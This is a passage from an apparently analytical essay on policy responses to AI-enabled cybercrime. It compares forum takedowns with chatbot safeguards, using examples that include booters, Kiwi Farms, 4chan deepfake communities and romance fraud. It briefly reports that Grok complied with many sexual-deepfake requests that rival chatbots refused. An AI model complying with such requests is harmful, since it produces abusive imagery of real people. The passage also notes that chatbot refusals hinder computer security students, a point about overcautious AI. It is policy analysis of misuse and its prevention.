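There is even less evidence on diverting offenders to legal work. The creators of Mirai avoided prison partly by helping investigators and the security industry, but few forum members are such good programmers. Some operators do look for legal work. After the 2022 seizures, one advertised for programming jobs of any size. By 2026, forum members were complaining that this kind of freelance work had dried up. If AI removes the entry-level jobs that used to draw people out of cybercrime, diversion will become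 harder just as more people need it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that dealing with labour market disruption may matter more than some of the policing.

### Costs of intervening

People who lose a public forum may continue in private. When HackForums banned adverts for booters, the trade scattered across Discord and Telegram channels. Researchers could still follow the public Telegram channels, but the Discord channels were unstable and their records were incomplete. A successful ban can therefore make it harder to evaluate later ones.

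Safeguards have a similar drawback. A hosted chatbot keeps records that a company can check and police can request, while a model run on a home computer leaves no records with a provider. If strict safeguards drive a fraudster to an open-weight model, investigators lose some evidence, although the fraudster also loses some capability. Seizures can also produce evidence. In December 2024, police took down 27 booters and identified 300 users for further action.

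Closing a forum also punishes people who have done nothing illegal. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) notes that most members of such forums are barely active, and that being present does not imply substantive involvement in crime. Many discussions are harmless or ambiguous. An explanation of how a piece of malware works can help an attacker, but defenders need it too. Chatbot refusals cause the same problem for computer security students. A company can offer verified professionals a less restricted model, but a self-taught teenager would have trouble getting verified.

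The Kiwi Farms case also raises the question of who should decide whether a forum stays online. Cloudflare at first argued that dropping a customer over its content would set a bad precedent, and that it would rather follow a court order. It dropped the site within days, saying there was an immediate threat to life and the legal process was too slow. Few people will miss Kiwi Farms, but companies could give in to public pressure just as quickly over a forum that deserves protection.

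Displacement can be a success. Vu and colleagues point out that it would be one if DDoS attacks became a problem of a few skilled individuals instead of a mass-market crime. For AI misuse, a move to private groups could be good if most beginners can't follow, but bad if the groups recruit beginners and show them worse things.

### A rule for choosing

The choice can start from how people get the harmful result:

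- If a mainstream product works at once for anyone, change the product.
- If success needs teaching and adapted tools, act on the teachers and on the distribution of the tools.
- If both matter, combine the two.

Under the invented success rates used earlier to divide the credit, a forum member with a model would lose 34 percentage points on the know-how crime without the community and 20 without the model. For the finished tool, the same person would lose 5 points without the community and 75 without the model.

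No intervention reaches everyone, though, so a fairer comparison is

reduction = share of offenders reached × fall in their success rate

Suppose that closing a forum permanently cuts off one member in ten, while safeguards deny the model to half of all members. For the know-how crime, the closure reduces the average success rate by 0.1 × 34 = 3.4 points and the safeguards reduce it by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. The safeguards do more because they reach more members, even though the community matters more to success. The rule therefore identifies the most valuable target, but another target may be easier to act against. Using both measures would reduce the rate by about 12.6 points, if each reached members independently of the other.

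Grok and the 4chan threads are an easy test for the rule, because it was drawn from cases like them. Under the rule, the right response to Grok was to change the product, and the number of images on X did fall soon after the company restricted the tool. There were no teachers to ban, and warning millions of users one by one would have been hopeless. But the rule depends on the company being willing to act, and Grok still complied with many requests that rival chatbots refused. Hughes and colleagues argue that where a company tolerates or encourages abusive uses, governments have to regulate its business model and incentives.

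For the 4chan threads, the rule favors acting against educators and the places that host their guides and LoRAs. That is probably the right target, but the available measures are weak because members are anonymous and removed files get recovered. Safeguards would still help a little, since members also discussed Grok and other hosted models. There is no good evidence yet that any combination of these measures has reduced the number of images.

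The rule works poorly when a mainstream product is immediately usable for harm and the harmful request looks like an ordinary one. Romance fraudsters, for example, ask chatbots to translate and polish friendly messages. A company could block such requests only by making the product worse for everybody else, so banks, dating sites and police are better placed to act. The rule also works poorly for weapons that could kill thousands of people. A measure that deters 87% of casual users is not enough if one determined group remains, so society needs both strong safeguards and action against the group.

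The right choice for a given crime can also change while the authorities prepare to act. Within a few years, making sexual deepfakes went from a skill people learned on forums to a one-sentence request. If police spend two years building a case against the people who teach on a forum, beginners may no longer need those teachers by the time the case is ready.
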